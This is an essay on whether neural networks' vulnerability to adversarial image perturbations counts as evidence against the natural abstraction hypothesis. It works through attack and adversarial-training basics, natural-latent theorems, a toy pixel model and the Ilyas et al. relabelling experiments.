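# Whether adversarial vulnerability is evidence against the natural abstraction hypothesis

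## The hypothesis, adversarial examples, and the argument that sets them against each other

The natural abstraction hypothesis is the conjecture that the world offers a limited set of useful high-level concepts, and that very different minds, including people and artificial neural networks, will converge on them. An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered so slightly that people see no difference, but that causes a neural network to change its answer to a wrong one. Researchers have known for more than a decade that deep networks are vulnerable to such inputs, which looks like evidence that the concepts networks learn differ from human ones.

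Ortiz-Jiménez, Modas and colleagues (2020) give a typical example in *Optimism in the Face of Adversity*. They took a photograph from the web and computed three small changes to it that would fool VGG-16, an image classifier trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labeled photographs. One alters only a few pixels, another keeps the total change small, and the third limits how much any single pixel can change. Each altered picture is hard to tell from the original by eye, but VGG-16 mislabels all three. If the photograph showed a dog, a person would still see the dog in every version, so it would be awkward to say that VGG-16 has the same concept of a dog as the person does.

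### What the hypothesis claims

John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, set out the hypothesis in *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis*. It consists of three claims. The first is that, for most systems, the information that matters far away from the system is "much lower-dimensional than the system itself". For example, a gear in a gearbox consists of an enormous number of atoms, but predicting the rest of the gearbox requires only one number from it, the gear's angle of rotation. The second claim is that these low-dimensional summaries are the things people have concepts for, such as trees and cars. The third, convergence, is that a wide variety of cognitive architectures will learn roughly these same concepts.

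Wentworth treated the claims about the world and about human concepts as empirical, and hoped to prove theorems about convergence. He has since tried to define "summary" precisely using natural latents. A natural latent is a variable that several parts of a system each reveal and that, once known, makes the parts independent of one another. His interest is practical, because if convergence holds, people could point an AI system at a human concept and expect the system to have it already.

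In a reply to Wentworth, John Maxwell distinguished two versions of the hypothesis. The unique abstraction hypothesis holds that there is one natural way to carve up a given phenomenon, which people and machines will both find. The useful abstraction hypothesis holds that there are only a limited number of good ways, few enough that a machine that learns many of them will probably learn ours too. Traditional Polynesian navigators, for example, picture a reference island off to the side of their route and track its position against the stars, while modern sailors use a chart. Each group has trouble following the other's method. Since both methods work, the example is evidence against the unique version but hardly counts against the useful one. Maxwell believed only the useful version. He had also already considered adversarial examples, and suggested that networks are less biased than human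 perception towards smooth functions, where a small change in input makes a small change in output, and that attackers exploit this difference.

### How an attack works

An attacker works within a perturbation budget, the largest change the rules allow. Digital images store each pixel as three whole numbers from 0 to 255, for red, green and blue. Under the most common budget, written 8/255, the attacker may raise or lower each number by at most 8, about 3.1 per cent of the range. Other budgets limit the overall length of the change, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. Much of the research uses CIFAR-10, a collection of 32-by-32-pixel images in ten classes, such as cats and trucks. The attacker can change all 3,072 numbers in one of these images at once.

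The usual attack borrows the machinery of training. To train a network, a programmer computes the loss, a measure of how wrong the network's answer is, and then the gradient, which gives for every weight in the network the rate at which the loss would rise if that weight rose a little. Shifting the weights against the gradient improves the answer. An attacker leaves the weights alone and computes the gradient for the pixels instead:

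1. Feed in the picture with its correct label, and compute how the loss responds to each of the 3,072 numbers.
2. Move every number a small step in whichever direction raises the loss.
3. Pull back any number that has strayed more than 8 from its original value, or outside the range from 0 to 255.
4. Repeat on the altered picture until the network's answer changes or the attacker gives up.

Such tiny changes can have a large effect because they add up. Near a given image $x$, a network behaves almost like a linear function, so a change $r$ alters the loss by about $r \cdot g$, where $g$ is the gradient. If no entry of $r$ may exceed $\epsilon$ in size, the attacker raises the loss most by changing every entry by $\epsilon$ in whichever direction increases the loss, for a total increase of about $\epsilon \sum_i |g_i|$. Random changes of the same size mostly cancel. With 3,072 gradient entries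 of equal magnitude, the deliberate change moves the loss about 55 times (roughly $\sqrt{3{,}072}$) as far as a random one typically would. This fits the report by Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues that networks in practice tolerate a great deal of random noise but almost no adversarial noise.

The most successful defence is adversarial training: attack the network throughout its training and make it learn from the attacked pictures. Formally, the programmer looks for weights $\theta$ that achieve

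$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{r \in C} L(x+r,\,y;\,\theta)\Big]$$

where $L$ is the loss, $y$ the correct label and $C$ the set of changes within the budget. The inner maximum is the attack and the outer minimum is ordinary learning. It is expensive, sometimes fifty times the cost of standard training by the 2020 review's count, and the protection can be narrow, since a network that withstands one kind of budget may still fall to another.

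Robust accuracy is the share of test pictures that a network labels correctly and keeps labelling correctly under every change within the budget. Evaluators can't try every change, so they run a set of strong attacks and count the pictures that are still labelled correctly. The published figure is therefore an upper bound that a better attack could lower, as Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) point out in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*.

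An attack transfers when a change computed on one network also fools another. Transfer is common between networks trained on the same data. Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues attribute this to geometry: the directions in which a picture lies closest to a wrong answer are very similar across pictures and even across networks.

### Where robustness stands in 2026

The best model on RobustBench, the field's public leaderboard, had a robust accuracy of 73.71 per cent on CIFAR-10 in April 2026, at the 8/255 budget, and labels 93.68 per cent of unaltered pictures correctly. According to figures that Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues publish with the leaderboard, an ordinary network labels 94.78 per cent of unaltered pictures correctly and 0.00 per cent under attack. Robust accuracy has risen, but progress is slowing. An early, influential form of adversarial training from 2018 reached 44.04 per cent,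 and by late 2020 the best entry on RobustBench had reached 65.87. The present leader dates from 2024, and *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (June 2026) still lists it first. The runner-up, a modified copy of the leader, scored 75.28 per cent on the standard battery of attacks before a stronger one reduced that to 73.10.

Networks are less robust on harder tasks. With a hundred classes instead of ten, the best accuracy under attack on RobustBench is 42.66 per cent. CLIP, which OpenAI trained to match images with text rather than to choose from a fixed list of labels, is also vulnerable, and Salvatore and colleagues wrote in March 2026 that neural networks remain "nowhere near as robust as human vision". But CLIP dates from 2021, and its failures don't show how well the much larger vision-language models of 2026 would withstand attacks made for them.

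### The argument

Put as a deduction, the case against the hypothesis runs like this:

1. If the natural abstraction hypothesis holds, a well-trained image classifier has the human concept of, say, a cat.
2. Whoever or whatever has that concept does not change its verdict over an imperceptible difference.
3. Image classifiers do change their verdict over imperceptible differences.
4. So the natural abstraction hypothesis fails.

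The logic is fine. Anyone who wants to keep the hypothesis has to find a premise to reject, or has to shrink the conclusion.

In a review written before Wentworth's post, Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues state the critic's case clearly. They write that adversarial examples show that deep networks "do not base their decisions in the same abstractions that humans use". As evidence, they note that adversarial examples turn up in most applications of deep learning, that simple gradient methods find them, and that they transfer between networks. Some perturbations are even universal, meaning that a single fixed pattern fools a network on most of the images it is added to. If adversarial examples were isolated failures in an otherwise humanlike competence, they would probably be less orderly. Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues instead interpret them as a reflection of how networks normally make decisions.

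This requires a learning problem to have more than one good solution, which the review accepts. On this view, a person and a network both classify new pictures well but use different information in them. In one experiment the review describes, researchers kept only the part of each test picture that lay along the main directions of attack, and the network's accuracy barely changed. So the directions in which one can fool the network are the directions it uses to classify. The patterns it finds there are usually called non-robust features. They predict the label on ordinary pictures, but a small change can reverse them.

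If networks rely partly on such patterns, removing the patterns should make them less accurate, and it does. In *VanillaBench*, Bunzel (2026) compared 186 robust models with ordinary ones. On ImageNet, the robust models are 8.5 percentage points less accurate on unaltered pictures than ordinary models of the same architecture. On CIFAR-10, at 8/255, the average gap is 7.6 points, though for many of these models Bunzel had to use a related architecture as the baseline. It is hard to know how much of this loss is permanent. Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues note that extra training data narrows the gap, and the RobustBench leader, trained with 300 million synthetic images, is only about one point less accurate on unaltered pictures than the leaderboard's (smaller) ordinary network. People also seem to recognise things very well without non-robust features. The review leaves open whether there is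 a fundamental trade-off between robustness and accuracy, and Bunzel's averages do not settle the question.

### Ways to resist it

The premise that a well-trained classifier must have the human concept is stronger than what Wentworth claimed. In a short summary of the idea, Wentworth claims only that *most* human concepts are natural abstractions, and that architectures converge to "approximately the same abstract concepts". Perhaps "cat" is natural and the network's version is approximate, agreeing with ours everywhere except on pictures designed to make the two differ. But Wentworth also expects abstractions to be roughly discrete, so that a mind either uses the concept of a tree or does not, with no other concept arbitrarily close to "tree". A defender who relies on "approximately" gives up some of that discreteness. Maxwell's useful version is easier to defend, because on that version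 the network may have learned a different member of the limited set.

"Well-trained" is open to dispute as well. Image classifiers learn from labelled still pictures without having to predict what happens next, whereas people learn from moving scenes in which they act. Chris Olah, who studies the internals of networks, has proposed that very simple models are easy to understand, middling ones rely on confused concepts because they lack the capacity for the right ones, and stronger ones become understandable again as they approach human level. Image classifiers may be among the middling models. This defence is reasonable in a single case, but if defenders apply it to every network that fails, without specifying how much training should be enough, the hypothesis no longer predicts anything.

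The premise that having a concept means keeping one's verdict under adversarial perturbation confuses having a concept with detecting its instances. A controller might model a gearbox by the angle of each gear and read the angles off a camera. A smear of oil on the lens could make every reading wrong, but that would not show that the controller used some alien concept in place of angle. Similarly, a network might represent cats much as people do but have a poor way of getting from pixels to that representation. This objection to the premise is weaker for a plain classifier than for the controller, because a classifier does little with "cat" except apply it to pictures. If it misapplies the concept this easily, it is fair to ask in what sense it has the concept.

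The premise that *imperceptible* differences change a network's classification is close to plain fact for ordinary networks. It needs more care for robust ones, because a change within the attack budget can still be perceptible. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024), by Bartoldson and colleagues, who built the RobustBench leader, reports a test of this. They showed people the 2,629 attacked pictures, out of 10,000, that their model got wrong. People's average performance was 25 per cent lower than on the clean versions, and every participant dropped by at least 21 per cent. Assuming people would have got all the other pictures right, human accuracy under this attack is 90.46 per cent. GPT-4's would be 85.31 per cent on the same assumption. Bartoldson and colleagues classed 727 of the attacked pictures as invalid based on people's answers. Without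 those, the model still fails on 1,902 pictures, 19 per cent of the test set, so the premise still holds for the best network, but for fewer pictures than the leaderboard suggests.

The budget can also mislead in the opposite direction. Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues reproduce an image that a small but plainly visible change has turned into a picture of something else. A network that is robust to changes of that size has to keep the old label, which is now wrong. A network can therefore be robust within a budget without having the human concept, although robust networks do seem, on the whole, closer to human perception than ordinary ones.

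Someone could accept all three premises without giving up the whole hypothesis. A gear's angle still predicts the rest of the gearbox, however VGG-16 classifies a photograph, and human concepts may still be summaries of the kind Wentworth describes. The premises would undermine only the claim that people and image classifiers converge on the same abstractions. Transfer complicates even that conclusion, because networks that misclassify the same altered images have presumably converged on something with one another. It is harder to say whether that something is a feature of the world or only of the data, since the networks mostly learned from the same pictures.

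## What the mathematics of natural abstractions does and does not rule out

*Natural Latents* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025) proves part of the convergence theorem that Wentworth hoped for. It shows when one agent can be certain that another agent's concepts contain its own. Adversarial examples are not counterexamples to this result, although they look like them, and the reason they aren't only partly supports the hypothesis.

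### The two conditions

The setting has two observable parts of the world, $X_1$ and $X_2$, and a latent variable $\Lambda$, which is something an agent does not observe directly but uses to explain what it does observe. $\Lambda$ is a natural latent if it satisfies two conditions. Mediation means that, for an agent who knows $\Lambda$, neither part gives any further information about the other:

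$$P[X_1, X_2 \mid \Lambda] = P[X_1 \mid \Lambda]\; P[X_2 \mid \Lambda]$$

Redundancy means that either part is enough, by itself, to work out $\Lambda$. In other words, there are functions $f_1$ and $f_2$ such that

$$\Lambda = f_1(X_1) = f_2(X_2)$$

Temperature is an example of a natural latent, which contains only what the parts of a system have in common. In a gas at equilibrium, any reasonably large chunk gives the same temperature (redundancy), and someone who knows the temperature learns nothing more about one chunk by studying the molecules of another chunk far away (mediation). The exact state of every molecule would also satisfy mediation, but nobody could recover it from a single chunk. A constant, such as the number 7, satisfies redundancy trivially but doesn't explain the connection between the chunks.

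Few things satisfy these conditions exactly, so Wentworth and Lorell measure the errors in bits, where one bit is the uncertainty in a fair coin toss. The redundancy error is the entropy $H(\Lambda \mid X_j)$, the average uncertainty about $\Lambda$ that remains after seeing $X_j$. The mediation error is a Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the agent's actual distribution departs from one in which the parts are exactly independent given $\Lambda$.

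### The translation theorem

Suppose Alice and Bob each have a model of $X_1$ and $X_2$, with latents $\Lambda^A$ and $\Lambda^B$ that may have nothing obvious in common. The theorem assumes that both latents satisfy mediation, and that Alice and Bob assign the same probability to every possible observation:

$$P[X = x \mid M^A] = P[X = x \mid M^B] \quad \text{for all } x$$

where $M^A$ and $M^B$ are their models. Alice can then guarantee that her latent is a function of Bob's, whatever latent Bob happens to use, if and only if hers is a natural latent.

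The proof starts from Bob's latent, which explains the whole connection between the two parts, so any information that appears in both parts must also be in his latent. By redundancy, Alice's latent appears in both parts, so Bob's determines it. For the converse, suppose Alice's latent is determined by any latent Bob could choose. Bob could choose $X_1$ itself, because $X_1$ and $X_2$ are trivially independent given $X_1$, so $X_1$ alone must determine Alice's latent. He could also choose $X_2$, so $X_2$ alone must determine it too, which is the redundancy condition. If Bob's latent is also natural, each latent determines the other, and Alice and Bob have the same concept up to a change of notation.

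The guarantee weakens gradually as the conditions loosen. If Bob's latent mediates to within $\epsilon_{med}$ and Alice's is redundant to within $\epsilon_{red}$, then someone who knows Bob's latent has at most $\epsilon_{med} + 2\epsilon_{red}$ bits of uncertainty left about Alice's. Wentworth and Lorell apply this bound to a coin of unknown bias. Carol flips the coin in two batches of 1,000 and notes which side came up more often in each. The batches are independent given the bias, so the mediation error is zero. The two majorities nearly always match unless the coin is close to fair, and the redundancy error is 0.058 bits. By the theorem, the bias determines Carol's majority to within about 0.12 bits.

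### A label spread over 10,000 pixels

The same accounting works for a made-up world of pictures. The label $y$ is +1 or −1 with equal probability (cat or dog, say), and each picture has 10,000 pixels with values

$$x_i = 0.04\,y + n_i$$

where each $n_i$ is independent noise with a normal distribution and a standard deviation of 1. A single pixel is nearly useless, since someone guessing $y$ from its sign would be right 51.6 per cent of the time. But noise averages out. The average of all 10,000 pixels has a standard deviation of $1/\sqrt{10{,}000} = 0.01$ around $0.04y$. To get the label wrong, the noise would have to move the average by four standard deviations in the wrong direction, so its sign is right 99.997 per cent of the time. With 5,000 pixels the standard deviation is 0.0141, the margin is 2.83 standard deviations, and the accuracy is about 99.8 per cent.

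Let $X_1$ be the left half of the picture and $X_2$ the right half. Once the label $y$ is fixed, only independent noise remains, so mediation holds exactly. Redundancy nearly holds, because seeing one half reduces the average uncertainty about $y$ from one bit to about 0.0095 bits. The label is therefore very close to an exact natural latent. The theorem then guarantees that any latent that mediates exactly between the halves determines $y$ to within about 0.02 bits. So if an agent has the right probabilities for these pictures and a latent that fully accounts for the dependence between their halves, that latent almost completely determines the label.

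Now suppose an attacker shifts every pixel by 0.08, downwards if $y$ is +1 and upwards if it is −1. Each pixel becomes $-0.04y + n_i$, and the sign of the average is wrong 99.997 per cent of the time. The shift is about a twelfth of the noise in each pixel. Over the whole picture, the shift has a length of 8, while the noise typically has a length of about 100.

Redundancy, at least as the theorem defines it, holds here, since an observer who throws away half the pixels still gets the label right 99.8 per cent of the time. This redundancy protects against missing data but not against a tiny change that pushes every pixel the same way. Wentworth and Lorell suggest that systems which have to be robust to individual inputs will often track natural latents. That seems right when an input is missing or badly corrupted, but adversarial robustness is a different property because it requires withstanding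 small changes to many inputs at once.

### Two observers with the same latent

We can add one strong pixel, which equals $y$ 99 per cent of the time and $-y$ otherwise, independently of the noise in the other pixels. An observer who looks only at the sign of this pixel is right less often than one who averages the weak pixels. But a shift of 0.08 can't turn +1 into −1, so the attack doesn't change the first observer's answer.

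| Observer | Right on ordinary pictures | Right on attacked pictures |
|---|---|---|
| Averages the 10,000 weak pixels | 99.997% | 0.003% |
| Reads only the strong pixel | 99% | 99% |
| Combines everything in the best possible way | 99.9994% | 0.03% |

Both of the simpler observers track $y$, and $y$ is still approximately a natural latent. It also satisfies the conditions if $X_1$ is the strong pixel and $X_2$ is all the weak ones, although the strong pixel's error rate raises the redundancy error to 0.08 bits. Redundancy lets the observers differ. If several parts of the world each reveal the label, two observers can rely on different parts, agree on 99 per cent of ordinary pictures, and still differ completely in how easily an attacker fools them. It would be odd to conclude from the attack that they had different concepts.

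The construction is due, with slightly different numbers, to Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*. They weren't concerned with natural latents. They wanted to know why adversarial training makes networks less accurate on unaltered data, and they proved that in this world nobody can have both high accuracy and robustness. If the strong pixel is right with probability $p$, and a classifier errs on a fraction $\delta$ of ordinary pictures, then its robust accuracy is at most

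$$\frac{p}{1-p}\,\delta$$

against an attacker who can shift every pixel by twice the label's effect. With $p = 0.99$ the multiplier is 99. An observer who errs on 1 per cent of ordinary pictures can be right on as many as 99 per cent of attacked ones, but an observer who errs on only 0.1 per cent can't do better than 9.9 per cent.

When the strong pixel and the weak pixels disagree in an ordinary picture, the strong pixel is nearly always wrong, so an observer has to rely on the weak pixels in these cases to beat 99 per cent accuracy. An attacked picture usually has the same disagreement, but now the weak pixels are wrong. Nothing in the picture distinguishes the two situations, so the best possible observer misclassifies attacked pictures almost every time.

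This matters for one defence of the hypothesis, which is that image classifiers are vulnerable because they are undertrained or too weak. Tsipras and colleagues point out that their trade-off persists even with infinite data. More training on ordinary pictures would only make a classifier rely more firmly on the weak pixels. Changing the objective does help. They prove that, for a simple linear classifier with $p$ no higher than 0.975, standard training gives more than 99 per cent accuracy on ordinary pictures and less than 1 per cent under attack, while adversarial training gives an accuracy of $p$ on both. Adversarial training teaches the classifier to predict the label from different pixels, without giving it a new concept of the label.

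It is unclear whether photographs resemble the toy model. Tsipras and colleagues tested linear classifiers on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and found that ordinary training gives weight even to pixels only weakly correlated with the label. When they trained on the better-correlated pixels alone, the classifier became robust without any adversarial training. They also suggest that people may score below machine-learning models on some benchmarks because the models use brittle features that people ignore. If so, people are somewhat like the observer of the strong pixel. The toy model is therefore plausible for simple images, but handwritten digits and linear classifiers are much simpler than ImageNet photographs and the networks trained on them.

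### Where the theorem stops

In the pixel world, about one ordinary picture in a hundred has a strong pixel that disagrees with the weak ones, so all this can't be explained just by attacked pictures being rare under the distribution that the observers share. The combination of such weak pixels with the *original label* is much rarer, with a natural probability of about 0.003 per cent. With real photographs, the attacked image is probably rare in itself, since cameras seldom record the kind of pattern an attack adds.

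Either way, the theorem does not cover this case. Its errors are averages over the shared distribution, so rare events contribute little to them. Two yes-or-no latents that disagree on one picture in a thousand are still within about 0.011 bits of each other, well under the 0.02 bits that the theorem allows in the pixel example, but an attacker can search for the pictures on which they disagree. Worse, an attacker can change the pixels without changing the label, which breaks the relationship that made the pixels informative. The theorem describes only observations drawn from the distribution, so it has no implications for such interventions.

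But the critic can reply that Alice and Bob are ideal Bayesian reasoners. If they share a predictive distribution, the latent $y$, and its relationship to the pixels, then they compute the same probability of $y$ for every picture, including attacked ones, so an attack should fool both or neither. People and networks don't fail together in this way, so at least one assumption must be false of them. Perhaps their predictive distributions differ, or perhaps one of them does not use all the information in the picture. If the distributions differ, the theorem's main premise is false, and the theorem no longer guarantees a shared latent even on ordinary pictures.

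Roughly similar distributions are not enough in general. Wentworth and Lorell found in *Natural Latents Are Not Robust To Tiny Mixtures* (2024) that two agents can have nearly the same predictive distribution and very different natural latents. For example, suppose Alice believes that two strings of 1,000 random bits are always identical, so her natural latent is the entire string. Bob believes that the strings are independent, except for a one-in-a-million chance that they are copies, so his natural latent is a constant, to within about 0.001 bits. The divergence of Alice's distribution from Bob's is only about 20 bits, but her latent contains 1,000 bits and his contains none. The theorem is therefore much more robust to errors in the two conditions than to disagreement about the data.

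I doubt Alice and Bob are typical. One commenter on *Natural Latents Are Not Robust To Tiny Mixtures* questioned whether agents trained on somewhat different datasets would differ in this particular way, and the counterexample does not settle that. A person and a classifier have learned from different data, but nobody has shown whether they differ in the way the counterexample requires.

*A Robust Natural Latent Over A Mixed Distribution* offers a partial remedy. It proves that if a latent is natural over a mixture of distributions, and remains so as the proportions change, then it is approximately natural over each distribution separately. One could therefore mix ordinary and attacked pictures and check whether the label is still a natural latent. In the pixel world, the label fails this test between the left and right halves of the weak pixels, because with equal numbers of ordinary and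 attacked pictures, the weak pixels carry no information about $y$. The class that their pattern resembles is still shared by the two halves, and is a natural latent of the mixture. A network that tracks this resemblance is tracking a real feature of the data, but one that no longer matches the label once someone tampers with the pictures.

### How much support the theory has

In *Overview of John’s writing on natural abstractions*, the appendix to their critique of Wentworth's programme, Chan, Lang and Jenner (2023) warn against reading too much into the programme's theorems. Their main example is the telephone theorem, Wentworth's earlier result about information passing along a chain of variables. Wentworth had cited it to show that distant parts of a system interact only through a low-dimensional summary. Chan, Lang and Jenner reply that the theorem does not bound the size of the summary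 and still applies to chains in which no information is lost. It also concerns the limit of infinite distance, while they expect the interesting abstractions to occur at some finite stage of the chain.

The 2025 theorem addresses part of this, since it works with two finite observables and has explicit error bounds. It does not address two other limitations on their list. One is that the definitions depend on how we divide the world into variables. In the pixel world, for example, $y$ is very nearly a natural latent between two halves of the picture, but it is far from one between individual pixels, because each pixel leaves 0.999 of the original bit uncertain. Wentworth and Lorell recommend grouping observables into large chunks for this reason, and Wentworth has argued elsewhere that the local structure of the universe strongly favours one way of dividing it. That may work for gears and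 gases, but I know of no equally obvious division for the features inside a photograph.

The results also don't cover how an agent represents its abstractions. If one agent's latent variable determines another's, a translation from the first to the second exists, but it may be infeasible to compute, just as an encrypted message can contain all the information in the original and still be infeasible to decrypt. A network could therefore have the human concept in an information-theoretic sense and still be unable to use it reliably.

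Chan, Lang and Jenner found few public experiments on natural abstractions. Wentworth had reported that two attempts to calculate them in the Game of Life, a simple simulated world of cells on a grid, "basically did not work", and that an attempt on an image-generating network worked quite well, but he had not written up either project. Chan, Lang and Jenner propose a test on MNIST. A researcher would train a model of the probability of each image, find the smallest latent that makes the pixels independent, and check whether it corresponds to the digit plus something like handwriting style. They caution that the learned model will have its own adversarial examples, images to which it assigns a high probability although they look nothing like digits. The network and a person would then assign different probabilities to the same images, so a mismatch between their latents would not be surprising.

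The definitions also still need work. The redundancy condition above is deterministic, meaning that each part must almost completely determine the latent. Researchers also use a looser, stochastic version, and *Alfred Harwood's Shortform* describes attempts by Harwood and Jeremy Gillen to prove that wherever a stochastic natural latent exists, a deterministic one almost as good exists too. The 10,000-pixel example doesn't depend on whether this can be proved, because $y$ already nearly satisfies the deterministic condition.

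### Why limits on the theorem matter for alignment

A defender can accept all of this, because the theorem concerns only the natural latents that people and networks share on ordinary data. But Wentworth's practical aim of pointing an AI system at a human concept requires agreement beyond ordinary data. A system that acts on the concept will change its surroundings, sometimes into states that its training data did not contain, and this gets worse if it searches for whatever its concept rates most highly. A guarantee that holds on average over familiar situations is weakest in those unfamiliar states, where people would most want it.

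I don't think this makes the modest position worthless. In the pixel world, an engineer who finds that a system tracks $y$ through the weak pixels can retrain it to use the strong one, which seems much easier than giving it a concept it lacks. But the engineer has to know what the attacker can do and give up some accuracy. More importantly, the engineer has to know which pixel is the strong one. This is obvious in the example because the equations are given.

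### How far vulnerability should move anyone

The pixel example shows that vulnerability is *compatible* with a shared natural latent, which is a weak result. Plenty of evidence is compatible with a hypothesis and still counts heavily against it. What matters is how much more probable the evidence is if the hypothesis is false. With $H$ for the hypothesis and $V$ for the observation that ordinary networks are vulnerable, Bayes' theorem gives

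$$\frac{P(H \mid V)}{P(\text{not } H \mid V)} = \frac{P(V \mid H)}{P(V \mid \text{not } H)} \times \frac{P(H)}{P(\text{not } H)}$$

Take someone who starts at 50 per cent. The probabilities that follow are purely illustrative, and nobody has measured them.

Suppose $H$ is the modest claim that networks and people share latents on ordinary data. In a world like the pixel example, a network with the right latent would be vulnerable anyway, so one might put the probability of vulnerability at 0.90 if $H$ is true and 0.95 if it is false. The likelihood ratio is then 0.95, which lowers a prior of 50 per cent to about 49 per cent. If $H$ is instead the claim that networks have the human concept and apply it as people do, even to tampered inputs, vulnerability should be surprising. One might then put its probability at 0.20 if $H$ is true and 0.95 if it is false, which gives a ratio of 0.21 and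 lowers the same prior to about 17 per cent.

I expect defenders and critics to disagree mostly about the 0.90 and the 0.20, that is, about which hypothesis they are discussing and how often a network with the right concept would use weak evidence to detect it. The pixel example supports a high number for the modest claim only to the extent that real images resemble it.

A critic also cannot apply the ratio once for every network that fails. In the pixel world, the same shift fools every observer who pools the weak pixels, and Tsipras and colleagues suggest that this may be why adversarial examples transfer between real networks. After the first such failure, the next is almost certain whether or not the hypothesis is true, so a hundred vulnerable networks trained on the same photographs are much closer to one piece of evidence than to a hundred.

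## Dataset experiments on whether classifiers use real patterns that people cannot see

Tsipras and colleagues designed their pixel world so that thousands of pixels each carry a little real information about the label, which a network can use and an attacker can reverse. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) tested whether photographs contain anything similar by altering the training data and checking what networks could still learn. In their main experiment, a network learned to recognise ordinary photographs from patterns that people can't see.

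### Useful, robustly useful and non-robust features

A feature, in this framework, is any function $f$ that turns a picture into a number, such as a measure of how furry the picture looks. The label $y$ is +1 or −1, and Ilyas and colleagues scale each feature to have mean zero and variance one over the data. A feature is $\rho$-useful, for some $\rho > 0$, if it correlates with the label:

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\big[\,y \cdot f(x)\,\big] \ge \rho$$

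It is $\gamma$-robustly useful, for some $\gamma > 0$, if it still correlates with the label under attack:

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\inf_{\delta \in \Delta(x)} y \cdot f(x+\delta)\Big] \ge \gamma$$

where $\Delta(x)$ is the set of changes the attacker may make to picture $x$. The infimum means that the attacker picks the most damaging change separately for every picture. A useful, non-robust feature is $\rho$-useful for some $\rho$ well above zero and not $\gamma$-robustly useful for any $\gamma \ge 0$.

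In the pixel world, the average of the 10,000 weak pixels, once scaled, has a correlation of 0.97 with the label. An attacker who shifts every pixel by 0.08 changes that correlation to −0.97, while the strong pixel's correlation falls only from 0.98 to 0.90. Ordinary training doesn't take this difference into account, because it favors any feature that correlates with the label on the training data.

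### Learning from pictures that look mislabelled

The main experiment goes as follows:

1. Train an ordinary classifier on CIFAR-10. Ilyas and colleagues used ResNet-50, a common image network.
2. Choose a target class for each training picture, and attack the picture until the classifier assigns it to that class. The overall length of the change may be at most 0.5, with pixel values running from 0 to 1. Spread evenly, this is about 2.3 steps out of 255 for each number in the picture.
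3. Relabel the picture with the target class.
4. Train a new network from scratch on the relabelled pictures alone.
5. Test the new network on ordinary, unaltered pictures with their correct labels.

In one version, the target class is random. In the other, it is always the next class on the list, so every cat becomes a "deer" and every dog a "frog". To a person, both training sets look like photographs with the wrong labels. Someone who learned the names of animals from the second set would call every cat a deer and get every test picture wrong.

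The networks did much better than that. Ilyas and colleagues ran the experiment on CIFAR-10 and on a subset of ImageNet with nine broad animal classes:

| Training set | Accuracy on ordinary CIFAR-10 pictures | Accuracy on ordinary ImageNet animals |
|---|---|---|
| Original pictures and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Attacked, relabelled at random | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Attacked, relabelled as the next class | 43.7% | 64.4% |

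Random guessing would score 10 per cent on CIFAR-10. The networks also scored 55 and 44 per cent on CIFAR-10.1, a test set other researchers collected later, so the result does not depend on quirks of the original test pictures.

The next-class version is more convincing, despite its lower accuracy. With random labels, the attack may slightly strengthen some visible pattern of the target class, and a network could learn from that. Gabriel Goh, who published a comment on the paper, showed that this leakage is possible. In the next-class version, the visible patterns consistently indicate the wrong class, so any leakage is too small to help. A network that relied on them would give the shifted answer to the test pictures, but the new network did so 16.2 per cent of the time and gave the correct answer 43.7 per cent of the time.

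Ilyas and colleagues also repeated the procedure with attacks on a robust network, one whose answers rarely change when its input changes slightly. The new network then gave the correct answer only 5.8 per cent of the time and the shifted answer 65.5 per cent of the time. One would expect this result if attacks on ordinary networks add hidden but predictive patterns and attacks on robust networks mostly do not.

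### Taking the hidden patterns out

In a companion experiment, Ilyas and colleagues tried to remove non-robust features from the data. They used an adversarially trained network and recorded its representation of each training picture, meaning the activations in its last layer before the final decision. They then adjusted the pixels of an unrelated picture over 1,000 steps until the network's representation of it matched the recorded one, and gave the adjusted picture the original picture's label. The adjusted picture should contain what the network uses to recognise the class, while anything else in it comes from the unrelated picture and has no connection to the label.

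They trained a new network on these pictures in the ordinary way, without any attacks. As a control, they did the same with pictures rebuilt from an ordinary network's representations:

| How the network was trained (CIFAR-10) | Unaltered pictures | Attacks up to length 0.25 | Attacks up to length 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training, original pictures | 95.25% | 4.49% | 0.0% |
| Adversarial training, original pictures | 90.83% | 82.48% | 70.90% |
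| Ordinary training, pictures rebuilt from the robust network | 85.40% | 48.20% | 21.85% |
| Ordinary training, pictures rebuilt from the ordinary network | 87.68% | 0.82% | 0.0% |

So changing only the pictures makes ordinary training produce a partly robust network. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that the architecture or training algorithm makes vulnerability inevitable. But 21.85 per cent is far below 70.90 per cent, so either the rebuilt pictures still contain many non-robust patterns or the network has other weaknesses.

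Later tests made the result look weaker. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) repeated the experiment with AutoAttack, a stronger set of attacks. Robust accuracy was about 19 per cent against changes of length up to 0.5, and about 12 per cent against changes of up to 4/255 to each pixel value. They also trained four kinds of network on pictures rebuilt from a network that had been trained to withstand per-pixel changes. The least robust of the four had a robust accuracy of only 0.23 per cent. The removal experiment shows that data contribute to vulnerability, but it does not produce a dataset free of non-robust features.

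### Why the relabelling result is awkward for the hypothesis

The relabelling experiment makes one defence of the natural abstraction hypothesis much harder to maintain. According to that defence, the network has roughly the human concept of a cat, and attacks exploit random defects that training left in it. But random defects in one network should not teach another network to recognise real cats.

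Different architectures also seem to learn the same patterns. Ilyas and colleagues trained five architectures on the next-class pictures, and those that learned most from them were also fooled most often by attacks designed for the original ResNet-50. This suggests that attacks transfer because networks learn similar non-robust features. The natural abstraction hypothesis predicts convergence, but here the networks converge on features that people don't perceive. Ilyas and colleagues write that a tail or ears are "no more natural to a classifier than any other equally predictive feature".

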